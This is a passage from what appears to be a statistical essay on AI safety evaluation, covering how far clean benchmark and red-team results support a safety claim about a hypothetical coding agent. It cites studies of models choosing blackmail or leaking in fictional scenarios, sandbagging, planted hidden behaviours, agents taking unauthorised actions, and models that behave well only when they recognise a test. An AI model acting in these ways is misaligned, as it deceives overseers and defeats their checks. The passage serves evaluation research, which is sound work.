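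Gringras measured bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and over-refusal, which he calls *proxy safety properties*. He separates them from more consequential matters that he did not test, such as catastrophic risk and scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goals. Since even the well-understood properties depend on format and scaffold, he considers it an open question, at best, whether anyone can reliably evaluate catastrophic risks from agents. That worry is reasonable, but the 7.3-point drop can't be used to estimate how far off a test of scheming would be.

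### Why past agreement may not carry over

A correlation from a few models can be misleading. Across seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between skill at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge and performance on AgentHarm, which suggested a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

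A relationship may also weaken when the set of models changes. Among 21 models, those with more general knowledge were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety). After the researchers added 19 more models, the correlation was −0.16. The interval for the change includes zero, so the weakening could be due to chance, and the data don't show that newer models behave differently. They also give little reason to rely on the original −0.44.

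Selection can change the agreement too. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) found that a second safety classifier classified 9.1% of the responses that had passed the first as unsafe. The figure rose to 13.4% under stronger selection for a high score from a reward model, which rates the quality of responses. It fell to 6.8% under strong selection with a different reward model. These are rates of disagreement, because Wachi and colleagues don't treat either classifier as the truth, and some of the responses may have been safe. But a developer who measured 9.1% and then began to select more strongly would have to measure again.

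Kaur measured a gap between benchmark prompts and ordinary user queries, which is a further reason to doubt that benchmark results track how a model behaves in ordinary use. But she compared prompts and not behaviour, so she did not show that the results fail to track it. By another of her measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the user queries, so good results on both still don't show how a model would handle ordinary traffic. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic to compare the benchmarks with, so their distance from real attacks remains unknown.

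### From past cases to a link probability

The *link probability* is the probability that a link holds. One way to estimate it is to find earlier cases with a similar link and count how often it held. A correlation can't replace this estimate. The 0.72 correlation for AgentHarm describes how similarly two tests rank a group of models. It doesn't mean a model that passes one test has a 72% chance of being safe on the other.

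The evaluator should define what counts as success before looking at the results, as Gringras did with his margin of 2 points. For a link like Test A's, a case would be an earlier agent that passed a similar test and whose violation rate somebody later measured in use. The link held in that case if the rate was below the threshold. Agents that failed the test don't belong in the count, because the link applies only to agents that passed.

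The evaluator next chooses a *reference class*, the set of past cases to treat as similar enough to count. A broad class, such as every safety benchmark for language models, has many cases, but most have little to do with a coding agent's authority. A narrow class, such as coding agents from one developer, may have only two cases. Ulurmak and Kurban faced a similar choice in their survey. They decided not to pool results because the studies differed too much in their benchmarks, attacks and scoring, and they preferred structured comparison to counting votes. An evaluator who wants a link probability has to count some cases, but should be able to explain why each one belongs in the class. Published cases may also be unrepresentative if researchers are more likely to write up surprising failures than links that held.

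Some cases will be neither clear successes nor clear failures, and these are better recorded as unresolved. For example, if the link is that a high VCT score means novices do much better laboratory work, Hong and colleagues' trial looks like a failure, but its interval is too wide to rule out a doubling of the success rate. With seven successes, three failures and four unresolved cases, the share of links that held could be anywhere from 7 in 14 (50%) to 11 in 14 (79%).

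Suppose an evaluator has ten resolved cases and the link held in seven. The estimated success rate is 70%, but ten cases are too few to make that estimate precise. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method that Kaur recommends for reporting test results, gives a range of 35% to 93%. The lower limit is the success rate at which seven or more successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which seven or fewer would be equally rare.

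| Links that held | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 79% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 5% to 85% |

The link fails about two times in three at the lower limit and about one time in fifteen at the upper limit. A regulator would probably treat those situations very differently. Even a record of ten in ten is compatible with a link that fails three times in ten.

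If the evaluator needs a single number for the next case, a common choice is to add one success and one failure to the count:

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}=\frac{7+1}{10+2}\approx 67\%$$

Here $s$ is the number of links that held and $n$ is the number of cases. The formula follows from assuming that, before any cases came in, every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. Under that assumption 67% is a fair summary, but it should be reported with the range, since a few more cases could easily change it.

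All these intervals also assume that the cases are independent and come from the same process. Ten models from two developers may provide much less information than ten models from ten developers. Wang and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole developers when they calculated the interval for AgentHarm.

Change between model generations is harder to allow for. Suppose the link held for all five older models but for only two of the five newest. Even if generation made no difference, seven successes would be split at least this unevenly about one time in six, so the evaluator can't tell whether the link is weakening. Using only the newest models gives a success rate of two in five, with an interval from 5% to 85%, which is almost no information.

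As a compromise, the evaluator can give each older case half weight. The count becomes 4.5 successes in 7.5 cases, and the formula gives 5.5/9.5, or about 58%, with a range of roughly 27% to 85% under the same starting assumption. The half weight is a judgement, so the evaluator should also show the results for other weights. If the newest models can recognise tests and the older ones could not, it may be better to leave out the older cases.

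For a link like Test A's, there may be no suitable cases to count. Gringras compared benchmark scores with other benchmark scores, and Wang and colleagues say that none of their outside measures estimates harm in deployment. Without cases, the developer has to choose a link probability by judgement and should say so. Expert judgement can be very inaccurate. For the biology trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the people with language models and 12% of those without them would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%.

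## How much a single test result can show

A link probability applies only if its condition is true, and Test A's condition is that M oversteps in fewer than 1 in 100 tempting tasks. Before the developer can use the link, the 500 clean tasks have to support that condition, and we can calculate how strongly they do.

### The likelihood ratio for a clean result

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. Take two hypotheses about M, that it oversteps in 1 in 100 tempting tasks or in 1 in 200. A model with violation rate $p$ gets through one task cleanly with probability $1-p$. If the tasks are independent, these probabilities multiply, so it gets through $n$ tasks cleanly with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 500 tasks, that is 0.66% at the higher rate and 8.2% at the lower one. With $p_u$ for the higher (unsafe) rate and $p_s$ for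 the lower (safer) one, the likelihood ratio for a clean result is

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Here the ratio is 0.08. A ratio below 1 favours the lower rate, and a ratio of exactly 1 favours neither. To update a belief, we multiply the old odds by the ratio. If the developer began with even odds between the two rates, the odds are now about 12 to 1 in favour of the lower one.

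A likelihood ratio compares two particular hypotheses, and a different pair can give a very different ratio. If the two hypotheses are rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a model would pass Test A 61% of the time at the higher rate and 78% at the lower. The ratio is 0.61/0.78, or about 0.78, so a pass shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Test A is fairly strong evidence about whether M's rate is near 1 in 100, but it barely helps to separate rates near the threshold in S.

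### Why rare failures need very large tests

Kaur turns the formula around to find how many clean trials an evaluator needs. Let $\tau$ be the likelihood ratio that the evaluator wants to reach, such as 0.1 for a tenfold shift towards safety, and let $r$ be the lower rate divided by the higher one. Then

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]}\;\approx\;\frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u(1-r)}$$

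The right choice of $\tau$ depends on how serious a mistake would be. Kaur sets $r$ to one half because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. The table gives her results for four values of the higher rate. The last column shows how many trials it takes before a model at that rate has less than a 5% chance of passing with no failures.

| Higher rate | Clean trials for a twofold shift | Tenfold | Hundredfold | Under 5% chance of passing |
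|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 | 299,572 |

A test has to be ten times larger when failures are ten times rarer. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, is large enough for a tenfold shift when the rate in question is 1 in 100, but about 90 times too small when it is 1 in 10,000. The choice of $r$ matters much less. At 1 in 100, 255 clean trials are enough for the tenfold shift if the lower rate is a tenth of the higher one instead of half, and no choice of lower rate reduces the required number of trials below 230.

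Kaur calls the most that one result can move the odds under a fixed testing budget the *evidential ceiling*. For a benchmark, the best possible evidence of safety is a clean result on as many trials as the budget allows. If $N_{\max}$ is that number, the clean result reaches $\tau$ only for rates above roughly

$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}$$

With 100,000 independent prompts, this is about 1 in 72,000 for a twofold shift. Below that rate, even a perfect score would not double the odds of the lower rate. Reanalysing the recorded passes and failures cannot change this, but a more sensitive scorer can, because it counts more events. The developer could count, for example, the times M drafts an unauthorised command and then deletes it. Near misses are more common than violations, so a test of the same size provides more evidence about their rate, but the developer then also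 needs to establish how near misses relate to violations.

This result is conditional, although Kaur calls it an impossibility result. She doesn't claim that any particular kind of harm is this rare, and the limit of 100,000 prompts is her assumption about what laboratories can afford. With ten million prompts, the boundary would be about 1 in 7 million. Running that many may be feasible for short questions that a program can grade, but probably not for coding tasks that take an agent an hour each.

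A clean result also sets an upper limit on the failure rate in the test, and calculating this limit doesn't require a second hypothesis. The 95% limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. Solving $(1-p)^n=0.05$ gives $p=1-0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. No failures in 520 trials gives a limit of 0.57%. For Test A's 500 tasks, the limit is 0.60%, which satisfies the condition in the link but is six times the threshold in S.

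### When a clean result outweighs a failure

Suppose Test A had found one violation instead of none. The probability of exactly one violation in $n$ tasks is $np(1-p)^{n-1}$, so the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_1=\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}$$

When $r$ is one half, the violation doubles the odds of the higher rate, and the remaining clean tasks lower them again. Kaur compares the two results for a test of 520 prompts. The table gives her figures as factors and adds a row for 1 in 500, calculated from the same formulas.

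| Higher rate (the lower is half of it) | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 towards the lower rate | 6.8 towards the lower rate |
| 1 in 200 | 3.7 towards the lower rate | 1.8 towards the lower rate |
| 1 in 500 | 1.7 towards the lower rate | 1.2 towards the higher rate |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 towards the lower rate | 1.5 towards the higher rate |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 towards the lower rate | 1.95 towards the higher rate |

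One failure is stronger evidence than a clean result if the failures in question are rarer than about 1 in 750, and weaker if they are more common. This threshold is proportional to $1/n$, so in a larger test a clean result remains the stronger evidence down to lower failure rates.

Kaur emphasises the cases where a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure, since they count against the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. But she notes that at rates above about 1 in 375, a single failure in 520 also favours the lower rate. We would expect about five failures at 1 in 100 and between two and three at 1 in 200, so seeing only one is mildly reassuring. The clean result outweighs a failure that favours the higher rate only in the narrow range from about 1 in 750 to 1 in 375.

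All of this concerns how often a model fails. A failure that testers can reproduce, like the violation in Test C, is also evidence that the model can fail in this way at all. If the testers would report such a failure with probability $\varepsilon$ for a model incapable of it, the likelihood ratio is $1/\varepsilon$, or 20 if $\varepsilon$ is 5%. Kaur warns against comparing this ratio with the ratio for a clean result, because the two refer to different hypotheses.

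Automated scorers can have a high $\varepsilon$. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing, describes a red-team run that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. By its rough figures, a scorer that looks for telltale words flags 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless replies, a likelihood ratio of 3. If 1 in 100 responses is harmful, only about 3% of the flagged ones are. Rerunning the test wouldn't help, since the scorer would flag the same phrase again. So for Test C, someone should read the logs and check that nobody had authorised the action.

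### Red-team campaigns

The same formula works for red-teaming if we replace the two violation rates with two success rates. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against a model with the fault, and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable model. If $n$ independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

The strength of the evidence from a test result depends on the gap between the rates for bad and acceptable models. In Kaur's illustration, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign shifts the odds ninefold toward the model being acceptable. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as much for a rate of 1 in 1,000. If a procedure instead succeeds against 90% of bad models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed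 campaigns shift the odds by a factor of only 7.6. Readers can't distinguish these two procedures if a report gives only the attack success rate.

In Test B, $q_1$ is 40% and all five campaigns failed. The developer has not measured $q_0$, which may be above zero. S allows M to overstep occasionally, so a skilled red team might sometimes succeed against a model for which S is true.

| Assumed success rate against acceptable models | Likelihood ratio | Shift towards the acceptable hypothesis |
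|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.078 | 13-fold |
| 5% | 0.10 | 10-fold |
| 20% | 0.24 | 4-fold |
| 40% | 1 | none |

The number of campaigns also matters, and it's easy to miscount. An expert who sends M a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial, because the prompts aren't independent. If the expert starts with a bad idea, all hundred may fail for that reason. A second trial has to start from scratch, with a different operator or random seed and no knowledge of the first attempt. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her framework in their own favour by counting each prompt as a trial.

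Hours of work can't replace a count of trials either. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking a set of filters against misuse without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that reliably gets detailed answers to a whole set of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To turn this into a likelihood ratio, we would need to know how many separate attempts the hours represent and how often the same effort finds a universal jailbreak in a system that has one. The red-teamers found vulnerabilities at a lower rate than in the other systems they attacked, which suggests that their failure to find a universal jailbreak wasn't simply due to a lack of skill.

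### Measuring the two success rates

Measuring $q_1$ requires a positive control, like the one in Test B. Kaur says laboratories routinely build these reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

One control cannot establish a general success rate, though. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret geopolitical loyalties, and to avoid admitting it. They had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Success varied widely between behaviours. The agent identified one labelled "Animal Welfare" in 60 of 64 runs, but one labelled "Defer To Users" in only 17 of 64. If we ignore false alarms, a single audit that finds nothing lowers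 the odds that a model has the behaviour by a factor of 16 for one like "Animal Welfare", but only 1.4 for one like "Defer To Users".

How a model acquired the behaviour also matters. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but in an average of only about 31% on models that learned it from example conversations. A developer who plants a fault in a control model therefore has to ask whether M would have acquired the same fault in a similar way.

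A rate measured from a few campaigns is also uncertain. If Test B's 40% means 4 successes in 10 against the control, the 95% interval runs from 12% to 74%. At the lower end, five failed campaigns against M would shift the odds by less than a factor of two, even if $q_0$ were zero. With 40 successes in 100, the shift at the lower end would be about sixfold.

The red team also has to run the same kind of campaign against M as against the control. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a defined quantity, which depends on the attacker's goals, the allowed methods, the judge, and how the evaluator aggregates repeated attempts. The paper likens a mismatch to comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. Since repeated attempts raise the chance of success, the 40% doesn't apply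 to M if the red team made 50 attempts at each idea against the control but only one against M.

Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires models that are known to be acceptable. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes one attempt to measure false alarms, using models that might be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests). In a trial game, a team examined five models for 40 person-hours and gave the three that were not sandbagging a 15%, 15% and 30% probability of doing so. The researchers counted none of these as false alarms.

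Three models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If Test B's red team has no successes against three acceptable models, the 95% upper limit on $q_0$ is 63%. If that were all the developer knew about the red team, $q_0$ could be higher than $q_1$, and the failed campaigns might not be evidence of safety. With no successes against 30 acceptable models, the limit falls to 9.5%, and Test B then shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of nearly eight or more, provided that the 40% figure is right. Using the upper limit in place of an estimate of $q_0$ is cautious, because a higher $q_0$ makes a failed campaign weaker evidence of safety.

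### Correcting for related prompts

Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them correctly will probably handle the others correctly too. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*. If each family has $m$ prompts and the correlation between results within a family is $\rho$, the *effective sample size* is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

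For families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so about 29% of the nominal sample remains. If Test A has 20 such families, its 500 tasks provide as much information as about 147 independent ones. The likelihood ratio between rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 then rises from 0.08 to 0.48, so the result shifts the odds twofold instead of 12-fold.

Kaur points out that putting the effective size into the formula for independent trials is only an approximation. She recommends a *beta-binomial* model, in which the violation rate varies from family to family. The table shows that the approximation is too pessimistic for Test A.

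| How the developer treats the 500 tasks | Chance of passing at a rate of 1 in 100 | Shift towards 1 in 200 | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As independent | 0.7% | 12-fold | 0.6% |
| Beta-binomial model | 8% | 3.5-fold | 1.2% |
| As 147 independent tasks | 23% | 2-fold | 2.0% |

Even under the better model, the upper limit is now above 1 in 100, so Test A no longer meets the condition in its own link with 95% confidence. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and a test with no failures can't show whether it is right. The developer would have to estimate the correlation from another model that failed some of the tasks.

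Repeated samples from one prompt also form a family. Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, which Kaur criticised for omitting the number of responses, notes that one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses. The overall failure rate was only about 1%, which suggests that responses to the same prompt are strongly correlated.

### Reporting the result

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for reporting a red-team exercise that found nothing. Most of the fields are for numbers that a laboratory should already have. Here are the main fields for Tests A and B, assuming the families described above for Test A and a $q_0$ of 5% for Test B.

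| Field | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Trial unit | One task | One campaign |
| Trials and failures | 500 and 0 | 5 and 0 |
| 95% upper limit, independent trials | 0.6% of tasks | 45% of campaigns |
| 95% upper limit, allowing for families | 1.2% of tasks | Unknown |
| Rate for a bad model | 1 in 100 (chosen) | 40% (measured on the control) |
| Rate for an acceptable model | 1 in 200 (chosen) | 5% (assumed) |
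| Likelihood ratio | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The 45% limit for Test B is higher than the control's 40%, so five campaigns can't rule out at the 95% level that M is as easy to break as the control. The likelihood ratio still favours the acceptable hypothesis about tenfold. These results are consistent because the limit comes from testing one rate at a time, while the ratio compares two rates.

The template also covers how similar the test prompts are to those in deployment and whether a model still passes when someone rewords the test prompts. Few developers publish enough to fill it in. In a preliminary review of nine documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials, and none with the information needed to correct for related prompts.

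### What the bounds assume

Kaur calls her mathematics elementary and does not claim it is new. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the underlying bound for zero failures in 1983. Kaur's contribution is to apply the bound to the design of safety tests, and that application depends on several assumptions.

She had to assume the harm rates in her audit of eight evaluation suites because published estimates are sparse. The only figure specific to each suite is its size, which ranges from 250 to 2,100 items. If one model's harm rate were 1 in 100 and another's were half that, the suites would have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per model. Showing that one model is below a given rate is easier, which is why 299 prompts were enough in the earlier table. She also put different kinds of tests on one scale, including a suite that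 measures whether models refuse harmless requests and a multiple-choice test. She considers the exact percentages unreliable, but still expects current benchmarks to be large enough for rates of 1 in 100 and far too small for 1 in 10,000.

The bounds also assume approximately independent trials. If a model detects the test and behaves well throughout as a result, the trials are far from independent, because thousands of clean results may have a single cause. Kaur argues that this would make a clean result even less informative than her formula suggests, though she doesn't claim to have proved it. She adds that the boundary could move in the other direction if adaptive testing can find rare failures with far fewer trials, because her limit on feasible tests would no longer apply.

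### Sampling that makes rare failures common

One family of methods already does this for a narrower problem, the probability that a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use *importance sampling*. They alter a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sample from that version, and correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful response, each such response counts as a thousandth of a failure. With $k$ sampled responses $x_i$, and $h(x_i)=1$ for a harmful one, the estimate is

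$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

The estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling across 313 harmful requests and five open models, while using a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. The method can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no failures about 95% of the time. Kaur's limit doesn't apply because it covers only samples drawn at the original failure rate.

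But each estimate is for one prompt. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the requests, the probability of harm sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability rose from about 1 in a million to 19% in Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft. The researchers could predict the worst-case risk on unseen prompts from a sample of prompts, but both sets consisted of paraphrases of the same requests, so someone still has to know what users will ask.

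The estimate can also be too low. If the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of failure that the original produces, a small sample will probably miss it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on events with known probabilities down to 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the estimates from GPT-2, a small early language model, were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth in 95% of repeated runs. That is impressive with 128 samples per estimate after training, but an error that large could easily change whether a system is judged to meet a threshold.

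In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues avoid estimation error by searching for harmful responses and adding up the model's exact probabilities of producing them. Any responses they miss could only raise the total, so the total is a guaranteed lower limit on the probability of a response that the scorer counts as harmful. For one request about explosives, the lower limit was about 4 in 10 million, while the upper limit from ordinary sampling was about 5%. A lower limit can prove that a model is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough. To show that a model is safe enough, Nazeri and colleagues still rely on the same kind of upper limit as Kaur.

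For Model M, importance sampling would be most useful for following up Test C. The developer has M's weights, which the method requires, and could estimate how often M oversteps when it starts from the conditions of that project. This would be harder than making an estimate for a single response, because the correction multiplies over every word M writes. Yang and colleagues warn that small differences at each step can make the result unstable over a long task. The estimate also wouldn't show how often customers create those conditions.

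## Turning a test result and an uncertain link into a belief

Test A's 500 clean tasks are good evidence that M oversteps in fewer than 1 in 100 tempting tasks. But the developer wants to know about S, and the link between the two may not hold. Dempster's construction, the core of Dempster-Shafer theory, counts the probability that a piece of evidence is sound as support for a claim and treats the remaining probability as ignorance.

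### Dempster's construction

The analyst starts with a question for which probabilities are available. For each possible answer $\theta$ to that question, the analyst works out which answers to a second question remain possible, given what the test found. Call this set $\Gamma(\theta)$. The probability of $\theta$ then becomes mass on $\Gamma(\theta)$, and if several values of $\theta$ lead to the same set, their probabilities add up:

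$$m(B)=\sum_{\theta:\,\Gamma(\theta)=B}P(\theta)$$

In *Theory of belief functions*, Denœux interprets $m(B)$ as the probability of knowing only that the answer lies in $B$. The mass on the whole set is therefore the probability of knowing nothing about the answer.

For Test A, the first question is whether the test could have distinguished S from U, and the second is whether S or U is true. The answer to the first depends on whether the test would have caught M if M overstepped in at least 1 in 100 tempting tasks, and on whether the link holds. A model with a violation rate of exactly 1 in 100 has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.993 chance of being caught, and a higher rate makes detection more likely. Suppose the developer sets the probability that the link holds at 0.6.

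| Would the test have caught a bad model? | Does the link hold? | Probability | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.993 × 0.6 = 0.596 | S |
| Yes | No | 0.993 × 0.4 = 0.397 | S or U |
| No | Yes | 0.007 × 0.6 = 0.004 | S or U |
| No | No | 0.007 × 0.4 = 0.003 | S or U |

Only the first row implies S, so S gets a mass of 0.60 and the other 0.40 is ignorance. No row implies U alone, so the belief in U is 0. Dempster (2007), in *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians*, writes such a result as three probabilities, "for", "against" and "don't know", which here are 0.60, 0 and 0.40.

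This suits proxy evaluations because the developer needs probabilities only for the first question. Nobody has a long record of agents like M that did or did not satisfy S, but the developer can calculate how often a test of 500 tasks would catch a bad model. Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, says the theory is mainly useful for turning frequencies from several related questions into separate arguments about a question that has no good frequencies of its own. He also points out that the bigger problem with an estimate is often that it is irrelevant, not that it is rough. Someone might estimate the burglary rate in Los Angeles fairly well and still learn little about the risk to one house on one sunny afternoon.

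Pearl (1990) criticised the theory because its beliefs are "probabilities of provability". The belief of 0.60 is the probability that Test A establishes S, but a developer deciding on a release wants the probability that S is true. Shafer replies that sometimes nobody can construct a convincing probability that a claim is true. His reply is persuasive only if the probabilities used to calculate the belief have a better basis. In Test A, the 0.993 does, but the 0.6 is a judgement that critics could challenge just as they could a direct estimate of S.

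### The masses for the three tests

There is a shortcut to the same result. The developer first assigns masses as if the link certainly held, and then *discounts* them. With $\lambda$ for the link probability and $\Omega$ for the whole set of answers, the formula in Martin (2010), *Theory of belief functions*, is

$$m^{\lambda}(B)=\lambda\,m(B)\ \text{ for } B\neq\Omega,\qquad m^{\lambda}(\Omega)=1-\lambda\,\bigl(1-m(\Omega)\bigr)$$

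Every specific conclusion keeps a share $\lambda$ of its mass, and the rest goes to ignorance.

If M had a fault as easy to find as the control's, Test B's five independent campaigns would have found it with probability 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92. The developer gives this link a probability of 0.54, because M may be better than the control at recognising a red team and may have a different kind of fault. The testers in Test C reproduced the violation, so the developer treats the finding as certain and doubts only whether the same conditions will arise often enough to make S false.

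| Test | Before discounting | Link probability | Mass on S | Mass on U | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.993 on S | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.92 on S | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 on U | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The formula also shows how little a longer Test A would achieve.

| Clean tasks | Before discounting | Mass on S |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.951 | 0.57 |
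| 500 | 0.993 | 0.596 |
| 1,000 | 0.99996 | 0.600 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.000 | 0.600 |

The mass on S can't exceed the link probability of 0.6, however many tasks the developer adds. Raising the link probability to 0.8, perhaps by showing that M behaves the same in simulated and real offices, would raise the mass to 0.79 with no extra tasks.

A longer test can help if the developer uses it to support a different link. After 5,000 clean tasks, the developer could use the link "if the violation rate on these tempting tasks is below 1 in 1,000, then S". The test would again have had a 0.993 probability of catching a model whose violation rate was exactly 1 in 1,000. This link doesn't assume that M oversteps ten times less often when nothing tempts it, so the developer can give it a higher probability, maybe 0.75, which becomes the new ceiling. The doubt about whether M recognises a simulation remains.

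### What the masses take for granted

The calculation treats a clean test like a witness who would have reported any problem. Shafer traces this reasoning about testimony to George Hooper in 1699, before Bayesian probability existed. The reasoning depends on several assumptions that are easy to miss when the evidence is a software test.

The table assumes that an acceptable model never fails. That is false for Test A, since a model that oversteps in 1 in 200 tempting tasks meets the link's condition and still has a 92% chance of at least one violation in 500 tasks. To allow for this, we can add a third possibility to Dempster's first question, namely that the test was so sensitive that it would have caught an acceptable model too. The clean result rules this possibility out, so we drop it and rescale the others to sum to one. If a bad model fails the test with probability $d$ and an acceptable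 one with probability $f$, the mass on the acceptable hypothesis before discounting is

$$\frac{d-f}{1-f}=1-\frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio for a clean result, so the mass is one minus that ratio. This assumes that whenever the test would have caught an acceptable model, it would also have caught a bad one. For Test B, a 5% success rate against acceptable models gives a ratio of 0.10, and the mass on S falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. The change is larger for Test A, especially if the 500 tasks come from 20 families of related tasks.

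| Assumptions about Test A | Before discounting | Mass on S |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tasks, acceptable models never fail | 0.993 | 0.60 |
| Independent tasks, acceptable models overstep in 1 in 200 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Related tasks, acceptable models never fail | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Related tasks, acceptable models overstep in 1 in 200 | 0.71 | 0.43 |

The running example keeps the simplest version, with 0.60 for Test A. A real assessment should use the row that fits the test.

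How much a clean test result should raise our belief also depends on whether we would have heard about a bad one. Shafer discusses a puzzle in which a prison will execute one of three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, each with probability 1/3. Art persuades a guard to name one of the other two who will go free, and the guard names Carl. If the guard chooses at random when both Bob and Carl will go free, Art's risk is still 1/3. It does not rise to 1/2 just because only he and Bob remain, since the guard could have named someone whatever Art's fate. Similarly, a developer who runs many tests and publishes only a clean one would probably have a clean result to publish even if S were false. The figure of 0.60 therefore depends on the assumption that the developer would have reported Test A whatever the result.

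### When reliability depends on the truth

Ordinary discounting uses the same link probability whether S or U is true, which may be wrong for an AI agent. If M is unsafe, it may be unsafe partly because it has learned to behave well in anything that looks like a test. Test A would then be less reliable when M is unsafe, which is the case the developer most needs it to detect.

*Contextual discounting* allows a separate reliability for each true answer. Let $\lambda_S$ be the reliability of the test if S is true and $\lambda_U$ its reliability if U is true. For a source that supports only S, such as a clean test, the rule reduces to

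$$m'(\{S\})=\lambda_U\,m(\{S\}),\qquad m'(\{S,U\})=1-\lambda_U\,m(\{S\})$$

The formula no longer contains $\lambda_S$. A clean result can mislead the developer only if M is unsafe, so only the test's reliability in that case limits the support for S. For a result that supports only U, such as Test C's, the same reasoning leaves only $\lambda_S$.

Suppose the developer thinks Test A is 90% reliable if M is safe and 60% reliable if M is unsafe. Averaging these to 75% and discounting as usual would put a mass of 0.74 on S, while contextual discounting puts only 0.60 there. So when experts estimate the link for a clean test, it is better to ask them to imagine that M is unsafe and estimate how likely the test would have been to show it.

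### Opinions in subjective logic

Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, stores the same information in a slightly larger package. A *subjective opinion* about a claim consists of belief $b$, disbelief $d$, uncertainty $u$ and base rate $a$, where $b+d+u=1$. Disbelief is the mass on the claim's negation, and uncertainty is what Dempster-Shafer theory calls ignorance. The *base rate* is the probability that the analyst would give the claim with no evidence at all. It allows the analyst to turn an opinion into one expected probability:

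$$E=b+a\,u$$

The opinion about S based on Test A is (0.60, 0, 0.40). With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability of S is 0.80. If only one in ten comparable agents would satisfy S, the base rate is 0.1 and the expected probability is 0.64.

An analyst can also calculate an opinion from counts of successes $r$ and failures $s$:

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

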